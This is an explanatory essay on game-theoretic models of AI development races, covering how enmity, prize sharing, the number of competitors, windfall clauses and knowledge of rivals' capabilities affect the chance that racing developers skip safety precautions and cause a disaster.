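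The percentages in the table are not forecasts for any real race. They depend on the assumption that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If such a team had only a 50 percent chance of causing one, the two teams with μ = 1 would drop every precaution, and the risk of disaster would still be 50 percent.

### Luck in who finishes first

The highest score always wins in the basic model, so a tiny advantage can decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their version, the chance that one of two states wins depends on its lead in score and on a number m, which they call decisiveness. If its lead is d, it wins with probability

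1/(1 + e^(−md)),

where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. When m is very large, the model behaves like the original. When m is 10, a lead of 0.1 brings victory 73 percent of the time, and when m is 5, 62 percent.

Luck makes the states more careful, because a state that drops precautions is less sure of gaining anything from it. In the worked example, the formula for states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's gives a safety level of about 0.58 when m is 10 and 0.69 when m is 5, compared with 0.5 without luck. When m is 2, both states choose full safety.

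Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that rivals should be more careful early in a race, when progress is hard to predict. They point out that physicists in several countries published important results on nuclear fission before a bomb seemed within reach. Open publication shows that the physicists were not yet racing hard, but it is only indirect evidence of how carefully they guarded against accidents.

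### Whose precautions count

Only the winner's precautions matter in the basic model. Armstrong and colleagues reason that a team whose careless AI causes a disaster has, by definition, built its AI first. This makes sense if the finished technology is the only source of danger, but less sense if development itself involves dangerous tests, which a losing team may also carry out. The American satellite programme, for example, had a failed launch in December 1957 before it succeeded two months later.

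Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's precautions count too. A fraction γ of overall safety comes from the winner and the rest from the loser. Without luck, and with nobody's capability known, equilibrium safety for two states becomes

s = μ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)]/(2e),

up to a maximum of 1. In the worked example, if winner and loser count equally, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. A state's precautions cost it as much speed as before, but they now do only half as much to protect its own victory. The other half of their effect goes to protecting a rival's victory, which is worth nothing to it when e = 1. On this point the original model is too optimistic about any race in which the losers can also cause the disaster.

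### One choice, and one view of the danger

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once and keeps it. In practice, a laboratory might begin carelessly and become far more careful when its leaders come to believe that their next system could be the dangerous one. A team that is far behind might also stop trying to catch up by taking risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when competing great powers deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. In that model, a state that trails in the technology and is only moderately hostile to the leader doesn't use it unless it catches up. Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include this option to wait.

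The basic model also assumes that both teams know how dangerous it is to skip precautions. Small errors in this judgment can raise the risk considerably. Suppose that in the worked example one team underestimates the chance of disaster by a fifth at every level of safety, while its rival knows the true chance and is aware of the mistake. The optimistic team lowers its safety to about 0.38, its rival drops to about 0.46 to keep up, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 59 percent. If both teams make the same mistake, both choose 0.25 and the risk is 75 percent.

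Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar effect when states agree on the danger but differ in how bad they consider a disaster. They assume democracies consider it worse than autocracies do, as some research on military casualties suggests. In their model, a democracy is less careful when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because the autocracy takes fewer precautions and the democracy responds by reducing its own.

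The basic model caps enmity at 1, so no team prefers a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that some teams might hate each other that much, but set the case aside. Arthur Compton recalled that he would sooner have accepted Nazi rule than risk igniting the atmosphere, which suggests an enmity below 1 even in a world war. If some leaders would prefer a disaster, this casts doubt on the model's most hopeful feature, that all teams would do better if all were fully safe. Suppose two teams are equally matched, and each considers its rival's victory worse than a disaster by as much as its own victory is better. Each team's expected payoff is then 0 at every shared level of safety, so the two have no common interest in precautions.

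Armstrong and colleagues name several possible refinements to their model, including vaguer information about capability, enmity that varies between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. They considered the simple model "enough to gain useful insights". Their journal abstract is slightly more cautious than the one in the 2013 report, adding that the results point towards safer development if they persist in more realistic models.

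### Does safety always cost speed?

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, commented on Bostrom's account of the model for *Superintelligence 28*. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well and was mainly useful for testing assumptions and prompting richer models. He particularly doubted that safety trades off against capability as neatly as in the formula c − s. Customers might prefer companies that behave responsibly, and many researchers might care about safety for its own sake. If the field turned towards AI that works closely with people over long periods, making a system safer might also make it more useful.

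If Brundage is right that a particular precaution does not slow a team down, the team has no reason to skip it, however many rivals it has and however much it dislikes them. The argument for a race to the bottom therefore applies only to precautions that do take time, such as a long delay for testing after a system already works.

One member of the reading group replied that Brundage's points made little practical difference. They argued that developers need less outside help where commercial incentives already favour safety, so attention should go to the cases where incentives work against it. This is a reasonable view of where to direct effort, but it doesn't answer Brundage's doubt about how common those cases are, and a model that assumes the trade-off can't resolve that doubt either.

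## What happens when rivals are more hostile or the winner takes more?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team cuts its safety in the hope of turning a narrow defeat into a victory. The worse defeat would be for the team, the more reason it has to do this. A team that would be content for its rival to build the technology safely has little reason to take risks to win.

### The gap between winning and losing

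Enmity, e, is Armstrong and colleagues' measure of what a team loses when a rival wins safely. In the notation of the two-choice game, where winning is worth W, losing without a disaster L and a disaster D, it is

e = (W − L)/(W − D).

Hostility raises enmity, e, by lowering the loser's payoff, L, because an enemy may use the technology against the loser. A winner-take-all prize has the same effect in the model, because the loser gets little or none of the gains. Two firms whose managers are good friends still have an enmity of 1 if the one that finishes second goes bankrupt and bankruptcy is as bad for it as the disaster.

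Suppose winning is worth 10 and disaster is worth −10. If losing is worth 0, e is 0.5. If losing is worth −5, e is 0.75, and if it is worth −10, e is 1. A bigger prize also raises e. If losing is worth 0, raising the value of winning from 10 to 30 increases e from 0.5 to 0.75.

The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams that don't know anyone's capability, with winning worth 1 and disaster 0.

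| Enmity e | Value of a rival's safe win | Risk if μ = 1 | Risk if μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0% | 0% |

At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, winning is worth 0.5 more than losing. A fully safe team that gave up 0.01 of its safety would gain 0.005 from its better chance of winning and lose the same amount from the added danger. Teams choose full safety only if e is no greater than μ/n, so when skipping precautions adds more speed (a lower μ), the gap between winning and losing must be smaller for teams to stay fully safe.

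Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Based on the formula, another way may be to raise the loser's payoff directly, which doesn't require anyone to become friendlier.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where rivals can wait, higher enmity also raises the risk whenever it has an effect. Most of the model's parameters can raise or lower the risk, depending on the others. Enmity matters most for a state that is behind. A moderately hostile laggard will not gamble on a version of the technology it does not yet understand, but a very hostile one will if it is close enough to have a chance. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up. In the paper's example, Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might.

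In laboratory experiments, too, participants often take greater risks when the contest is closer to winner-take-all, according to a summary of earlier studies in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

How much the winner takes is separate from what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, so chance can still largely determine who wins a race for an enormous prize.

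### A promise to give the winnings away

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, mainly out of concern for fairness. AI developers who adopt it commit to donating a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model and finds that it could also make the race safer.

Two numbers describe a clause in this model. The pledge, τ, is the share of the prize that the winner donates. The donation enmity, d, measures how a firm feels about the money going to those causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The donation reaches the same causes whoever wins, so it adds the same amount to the winner's payoff and the loser's. The firms compete only for what is left, and behave as if their enmity were

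e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Two firms with e = 1 and μ = 1 face a 50 percent risk of disaster if neither knows anyone's capability. If both pledge half the prize and d is 0.4, their effective enmity falls to 0.625 and the risk to 20 percent. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.44, even though the winner gives away half the prize. A pledge of 62.5 percent would remove the risk and raise the expected payoff to 0.56.

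The paper concentrates on firms that will learn each other's capabilities once the race starts. Its standard case has two firms, e = 0.5 and μ = 2. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is about 23 percent and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. If both pledge everything, the winner and the loser receive the same payoff, so neither has a reason to cut safety and each is certain to get 1 − d. Both firms do better by signing if d is below about 0.4.

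Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they have less to lose. With e = 1 in the same case, each firm expects a payoff of only 0.29 without a clause, so it would accept a total pledge with a donation enmity as high as 0.71.

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can lose by signing first, but any firm can block it by refusing. It also depends on the winner keeping its word, and the paper acknowledges that a firm with a windfall large enough to trigger the clause might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

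The paper also argues, too optimistically, that firms which sign early would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. A leader with a comfortable margin would take full precautions anyway, so the clause only costs it money. In the standard case with d = 0.2, the paper's formulas imply that a leader that had pledged everything would prefer no clause about 64 percent of the time. Firms could often negotiate a smaller pledge once they know who is ahead, but not with a leader that is already fully safe. An early clause therefore needs to be legally binding before anyone knows who is likely to win. Tan (2025) finds in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that sharing the prize also restrains rivals that choose when to deploy.

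### How much of the haste comes from the prize

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the prize is the only reason to hurry. Gan adds impatience for the payoff and the hazard externality, which is the danger a lab's haste creates for its rivals.

The race covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research, so progress accelerates. A lab that puts half of its computing power into capability research completes the takeoff in 18 months and makes half of that progress in the last three months.

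The hazard rate comes from having a powerful model in use, which adds danger every month, and from training a more powerful model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A lab that goes slower therefore reaches each stage with more safety knowledge but also spends longer there. In Gan's baseline, the added knowledge lowers the risk more than the longer exposure raises it.

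A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Without one, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B. A losing lab therefore has a quarter of what the winner has, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75. The prize usually goes to a lab that arrives early, but not always. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other wins it 55 percent of the time.

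Suppose one of three labs considers taking a month longer. The delay would reduce its expected payoff by 2.75 percent, with 0.25 points from receiving the prize later and 2.5 points from being less likely to win it. The delay would also make everyone more likely to survive, but because the lab is responsible for a third of the danger, slowing down alone would help only a third as much as if all three labs did. The lab therefore slows down only if a month's delay by all three would raise the chance of survival by at least 8.25 percent of its current value.

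Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together. Their odds of winning the prize don't change, and each loses only 0.25 percent a month by waiting, so they accept any delay that improves survival by more than that. The table shows the results when full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan removes the contest for the prize by awarding it at random, and removes the hazard externality by making each lab count all the danger its own research creates.

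| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule almost bans capability research at first. The labs still develop the technology after 69 months because computing power keeps doubling, so even a tiny share of it eventually amounts to a lot of computing. The rule also maximises only the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out what customers gain from better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the labs.

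Racing raises the chance of catastrophe to 75 percent, which is 69 percentage points higher than under the common rule. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance falls to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If he removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger will take three times as much risk for any given gain in its odds of winning.

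When full-speed development carries only a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, racing adds about 21 percentage points to the risk. Removing the contest for the prize eliminates 69 percent of that increase if it is done first and 20 percent if it is done second, or 44 percent on average. Sharing the prize is therefore a partial remedy at either level of danger.

### Publication, restraint by one lab and the White House Accord

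Gan finds that complete openness would slow the labs to the same pace as a common rule. In this ideal case, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so no lab can get ahead and the contest disappears. Openness also removes the hazard externality, because each lab's research moves all three forward together, and the lab therefore faces the full danger of its own work along with the full benefit of arriving sooner.

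Real publication would fall short of this. A lab that publishes a few months late has a head start of that length, and any research it keeps private gives it a further reason to hurry. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The result helps explain why openness might slow a race, but it doesn't show that releasing more models or papers today would do so.

Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule that binds all three. If one lab cuts its research to the 0.06 percent that the rule would require, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of the reduction that the rule would achieve. A voluntary promise by all the labs would not last, since each would gain by speeding up again.

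Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies committed to internal safety controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as before.

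The audits could still make development safer if they led companies to do more safety work. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the racing labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 54 percent, which is a large benefit. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent. But the model does not include audits, so it can't show whether they would increase safety work this much.

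### Where the numbers come from

Gan presents his inputs as assumptions about one scenario, not as estimates of how real labs behave. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the 50 percent research share, and he chooses how much a head start affects the odds of winning so that the model produces that share. In the baseline, the other two motives are much too weak to make labs race that fast, so the contest has to supply the rest of the incentive. Citing the model as evidence that real labs are racing for the prize would therefore be circular.

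The method fails for some inputs. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs settle on 50 percent. When Gan keeps the original strength and shortens the takeoff to 12 months, labs race at the maximum of 95 percent. The method also fails if full-speed development carries less than about an 11.8 percent chance of catastrophe, because impatience and the hazard externality then push labs beyond 50 percent even without the contest.

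This second limit is a problem for Gan's argument because he cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are between 5 and 10 percent. He reasonably argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. But anyone who believes that a full-speed takeoff carries a risk of only about 10 percent should disregard his division between the two forces.

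### When rivals share the prize

In real markets, the second firm to launch a product rarely ends up with nothing. Customers can switch when a better product appears, and several companies can profit at once. A critic might therefore object that winner-take-all models exaggerate the danger.

Sharing the prize makes a race safer in all the models, but the size of the effect varies. With two teams and μ = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives zero risk once the loser's payoff is half of the winner's. If μ is 0.2, so that a team can gain a lot of speed by dropping precautions, the loser must get 90 percent of the winner's payoff before the risk disappears. A race could therefore be dangerous even in a market that looks well shared by ordinary standards.

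In Gan's baseline, the losers keep a quarter of what the winner has. If they keep half instead, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. It falls by about the same amount if the prize stays the same size but a head start counts for half as much. Even if speed has no effect on who wins, the risk is 12 percent, twice what it would be under a common rule, because each lab still ignores the danger it creates for the others.

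In Gan's model, spreading the rewards more evenly may also make it harder for a lab to lead by example. When one of three evenly matched labs slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is more than three times as large as the business each lab keeps. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up.

The objection also assumes that rivals value the prize as the market does. In these models, rivals respond to what they expect to gain and lose. If a company's leaders believe that the first advanced AI will dominate everything after it, the company will race as if the winner takes all, even if they are wrong. States may have stronger reasons to believe this, because military superiority is much harder to share than a market. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind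 a rival seemed unacceptable. This is a judgment about how governments might reason, not evidence that any has done so. A race between such governments would have an enmity close to 1, and companies' promises to give away their profits would do little to reduce it.

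## Do more rivals make a disaster more likely?

Several companies are trying to build advanced AI, and more could join them. In economic models of patent races, an extra firm can make the others work harder or less hard, depending on how they pay for research. In most models with a shared disaster risk, extra rivals make the race more dangerous. Limiting the number of competitors could reduce that danger, but it has drawbacks that some of these models omit.

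### Crowded races in the basic model

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and e and μ are both 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 80 percent and lowers each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.04. Extra rivals don't change how much a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning. But they make each team less likely to win, and because only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster, each team has less to lose by cutting safety.

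The effect can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. The table gives the risk of disaster in three cases.

| Teams | Nobody's capability known, e = 1, μ = 1 | Own capability known, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | Own capability known, e = 0.5, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 67% | 63% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 83% | 3.8% |

In the last column, only the weaker teams take risks and the most capable team always wins, so a disaster can happen only if every team is weak enough to cut safety. With two teams, a team cuts safety if its capability is in the bottom quarter of the range, and the chance that both do is 1 in 16. With five teams, any team in the bottom half cuts safety, but the chance that all five do is only 1 in 32. The best of five weak teams is also likely to be more capable than the better of two, so it takes smaller risks.

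Armstrong and colleagues compare only races with two and five teams, but their formula implies that the improvement doesn't last as more teams join. With ten teams, a team takes full precautions only if its capability is in the top twelfth of the range. The chance that all ten fall below that level is 42 percent, and the race is more dangerous than with two teams.

If every team's capability is public, adding teams always makes a disaster more likely, because the leader is more likely to have a close competitor. For example, at e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 8 to 19 percent.

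Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would help most. They think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the separated teams forgot what they knew of each other's capabilities. Splitting would also do little good when the risk is high. At e = 0.5, five teams that know only their own capabilities are safer than two only once μ passes about 3.8, and by then the risk is already down to about 5 percent. Having more teams is also safer only if each extra team brings its own talent, and splitting an existing team doesn't create any.

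### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom when it does.

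A simpler race than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose several equal firms compete, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on speed. The risk of disaster equals the share of its own resources that the winner spent on speed, so a winner that spent 5 percent creates a 5 percent risk. As in the earlier worked example, winning is worth 10, losing 0 and disaster −100, however long the race takes.

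| Firms | Share of resources spent on speed, and risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff | Payoff from dropping out if the others don't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3% | 0.4 | −4.3 |
| 3 | 5.7% | −2.6 | −5.7 |
| 5 | 6.8% | −4.9 | −6.8 |
| 10 | 7.6% | −6.6 | −7.6 |

When there are two firms, one that spends 10 percent more on speed improves its chance of winning by about 5 percent relative to its current chance. When there are five, the improvement is about 8 percent. The smaller a firm's share of the race, the more of any increase comes at its rivals' expense. Going from two firms to five therefore raises the industry's spending on speed by more than half, even if no new money comes in.

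With three or more firms in this example, each firm expects racing to leave it worse off and would prefer that nobody raced. But a firm that dropped out would do even worse, because it would give up its chance of the prize and still face the risk of disaster from the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar cutoff, which they call the critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, and above it they race even though they expect to end up worse off. Dziuda, one of the three researchers, told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that such firms race because others are racing and a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

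The researchers suggest that this could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and call for regulation while investing billions in the technology. A firm that would lose by slowing down alone might gain from a rule that slowed everyone. The behaviour can therefore be consistent with self-interest, but this doesn't show that any company believes the race it is in has a negative expected value.

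### When extra resources make firms safer

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes doom less likely if the number of firms is below the critical market size, and more likely if it is above. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few firms, because they would have fewer resources for safety.

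This is probably because the cutoff is also where waiting changes from harmful to beneficial. Firms that expect to gain from AGI hurry partly because they are impatient. With more resources, they will reach it fairly soon anyway, so they lose less by being careful. Firms that expect to lose from it benefit from delay, which postpones a likely disaster. When every firm has more resources, the race will end soon whatever any one firm does, so a firm's restraint delays the end less. If the firms in the simple example also discount the future, more resources reduce the risk when there are one or two firms and increase it when there are three or more.

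Dziuda's preferred policy is to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and progress. Support alone would speed up a crowded race that was already too fast, and a merger followed by a tight limit on computing power could leave the merged firm with too few resources for safety.

It is hard to know which side of the cutoff an industry is on. In the simple example, three firms are too many whenever the harm from a disaster exceeds the benefit of winning. Making the disaster worse hardly moves the cutoff, because it also makes each firm more careful. But that result depends on risk rising in proportion to spending on speed, and nobody has measured how the two are related for advanced AI.

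Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a public project can make the race safer, even though it adds a competitor, if the government designs it to put safety before speed. In the simple example, a third private firm raises the risk from 4.3 to 5.7 percent. If the third competitor is instead a public project of the same size that spends only 1 percent of its resources on speed, the risk falls slightly, to 4.1 percent. A project ten times as large would win about half the time and reduce the risk to 2.8 percent. A cautious public project needs to be big, or it will rarely win. In the example, the whole benefit comes from the project's chance of winning, and the private firms become slightly less careful than when only the two of them were racing. The researchers, however, say that the public project also encourages private firms to be more cautious.

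They also find that a firm can make the race safer by credibly committing to a slower pace, because its rivals should respond by slowing down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond this way only if the prize is large enough compared with the business each lab keeps.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms wait too long to release a product, at least from their own point of view. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to release an AI system that may be unsafe. It compares competing firms with firms that coordinate to maximise their joint profit, so it isolates the effect of competition but not the effect of adding more firms.

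The model has two periods. A firm that releases its system in the first period finds out whether it is safe. If it isn't, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws the system. A firm that waits can test its system internally, but the tests may miss a danger. It also sees how its rival's release went, and learns something about its own system if the two use similar technology. But a firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

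Suppose a safe system earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it 1 in liability. If two firms are in the market at once, they share the profit or the liability. The table applies the paper's formulas to three cases. In the first two, each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, tests catch every unsafe system, and the first mover keeps 80 percent of the market. In the third, the chance is 60 percent, tests catch three-quarters of unsafe systems, and the first mover keeps 55 percent of the market.

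| | Both wait | Release alone | Wait alone | Both release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems both safe or both unsafe | 0.225 | 0.260 | 0.090 | 0.175 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Each system's safety independent | 0.349 | 0.310 | 0.288 | 0.299 | Stag hunt |
| Both safe or both unsafe, weaker tests, smaller lead | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.100 | Both wait |

In the first case, both firms release untested systems although both would earn more by waiting. In the second, each firm will wait if it trusts the other to wait, but will release early if it expects the other to do so. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. Similar technology makes the race worse here because a firm with a safe system knows that its rival's is safe too. It is sure to face competition later, so it has more to gain from releasing first.

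The third case is a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm is tempted to wait. Each would rather have the other test the system on the public, so neither does, and both earn less than if both had released early. As a system becomes more likely to be unsafe, the outcome in the model changes from premature release to this kind of delay. When the risk is high enough, neither firm would release early even if they coordinated.

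The delay that Choi and colleagues call "insufficient entry" is insufficient only for maximising the firms' joint profit. In the third case, an early release causes an accident 60 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent if both firms wait and test. If an accident would do great harm to society and the two periods matter about equally, waiting is better for society under their own welfare analysis, so the free-riding that reduces the firms' profit would protect everyone else.

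An accident in this model harms the public and the firm that caused it, but it doesn't destroy the rival, and the firm can always withdraw the system afterwards. The model is therefore more useful for thinking about flawed products than about a shared disaster that ends the race. The firms also can't spend money on making their systems safer.

### What consolidation would cost

Fewer developers would mean fewer chances to learn. In Choi and colleagues' model, two early releases are better for society than one because the second shows whether another system is safe. They are only equally good if the two systems are certain to share the same flaws or if internal tests already reveal everything. But the model assumes that two firms releasing together split the market and so do no more total harm than one. If any release could cause a shared disaster, a second release would add to the danger,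 and after a fatal accident nobody would be left to use the lesson.

Choi and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's warning that relying on a few AI systems can create single points of failure. If banks, hospitals and government agencies all depend on the same model, one flaw could disrupt them all. So even if a merger makes developers less hasty, their mistakes could have wider effects.

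Having fewer developers could also give those that remain more power. Vipra and Korinek (2024) expect the market for the most capable models to become concentrated anyway, because of large economies of scale and scope. They want competition authorities to keep that market open and regulators to limit the systemic risks of concentration. Armstrong and colleagues' model can't be used to weigh these concerns against the benefits of a merger, because it includes only the teams' own payoffs. A sole developer would have no race to win, but it could still misuse its position, and customers unhappy with its safety record couldn't switch to a competitor.

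Merging companies within one country may also do little to reduce racing between countries. The essay *Should there be just one western AGI project* argues that it is unclear whether a single project would reduce racing between the United States and China. If the government justified the project as a way to beat China, pausing at the crucial time might be politically harder, even with a larger lead. The project could probably protect its models better against theft, but China might try harder to steal them.

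In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest version, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 therefore run the same risk as two states with an enmity of 1. If μ is 1, that risk is 50 percent. Merging five competing firms into two hostile government projects could therefore leave the risk unchanged.

The case for consolidation is stronger when new firms bring new money. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result about fragmentation assumes a fixed pool of resources, but a new AI company often attracts investors who would not have funded its rivals. If every developer's research can cause a disaster, new entrants can then increase the danger even if nobody becomes less careful. If each project carries an independent 5 percent risk, going from two projects to five raises the combined risk from just under 10 percent to about 23 percent. To keep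 the combined risk at the two-project level, each of the five would have to cut its own risk to about 2 percent. Some reduction is plausible, since in Gan's model labs may devote a smaller share of their computing power to capability research as others join, but it might not be enough.

Developers could get some of the benefits of a merger while staying separate. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources, and warns that fear of American antitrust law may deter companies from cooperating even when it would clearly help. Joint testing would preserve the variety of approaches and avoid giving one company control. But the prize for finishing first would remain, so the companies would still have a reason to hurry unless they also agreed on a pace.

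## Does knowing rivals' capabilities make the race safer?

Joint testing and shared research would also show developers how close they are to one another. This could calm rivals who hurry because they overestimate each other, but it could also make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own, and the danger rises when each learns its own. If everyone's capability then becomes public, the danger may rise further or fall, depending on the enmity between teams and how much speed they can gain by skipping precautions.

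### When each team knows only its own capability

Suppose a team knows its own capability, x, but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. In equilibrium, more capable teams take more precautions, and the more capable team still finishes first. The team therefore wins with probability x/μ.

As in the simplest version, the expected loss from a small cut in safety, ε, is ε times the chance of winning, here ε × x/μ. The gain depends on how many rivals the cut overtakes. Let s′ be the extra safety that a team chooses for each extra unit of capability. A unit of capability then adds only 1 − s′ to a team's score, so the cut overtakes rivals that are up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable. Each extra win is worth es, as before, and the expected gain is

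ε × es / [μ(1 − s′)].

The gain equals the loss when es = x(1 − s′), which gives s = x/(1 + e). With n teams, the same reasoning gives

s = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1.

For two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level equal to two-thirds of its capability. A team with a capability of 0.3 chooses 0.2, and even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.67. If neither team knew its own capability, both would choose full safety. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by being careless, because it will probably not win anyway. A strong team also chooses less than full safety, because stronger teams give up much of their advantage by taking more precautions, which leaves the scores close together. Capabilities range from 0 to 1 but scores only from 0 to a third, so a team that cuts its safety slightly overtakes three times as many possible rivals as it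 would if all teams were equally careful.

Ignorance is safer, but the teams probably wouldn't stay ignorant. In this example, two teams that know nothing about either team's capability can each expect a payoff of 0.75. If one secretly measured its own capability, it could expect about 0.76, because it would cut some precautions if it turned out to be weak. If both measured their own capability and each knew that the other had, each team's expected payoff would fall to 0.33.

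### When everyone knows who is ahead

If capabilities are public, what matters is the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of s. The second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so winning would be worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, or in other words if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can afford only

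s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1, because more caution would tempt the second team to overtake.

Suppose e is 0.5 and the two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The leader's safety level is 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a level just under 0.4, and it would prefer that to the payoff of 0.3 it would get if the leader won. The leader needs a capability advantage of at least 0.5 to take every precaution.

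The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams under all three assumptions about what they know.

| Enmity e | Capability weight μ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

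At μ = 1.5, public information is slightly safer than private information if enmity is 0.5, but slightly more dangerous if enmity is 1. With enmity at 0.5, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once μ exceeds about 1.67. The abstract of the 2013 report states that danger increases the more teams know about each other, which is too strong even for the report's own model. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the report that public information can be safer when μ and enmity are low.

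### Close races that nobody can see

Suppose two strong teams have capabilities of 2.9 and 2.8 out of a possible 3, and an enmity of 1. If each knows only its own capability, both take full precautions because each expects to win comfortably. If they also know each other's capability, the leader sees that its advantage is only 0.1 and cuts its safety to 0.1, which raises the risk of disaster from zero to 90 percent. In this model, a close race is dangerous only if the teams know it is close or if both are weak.

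Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer when one team is far ahead. If the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 0.4, a leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.75, in case its rival is nearly as capable. If it knew that it was 1.1 ahead, it would take full precautions.

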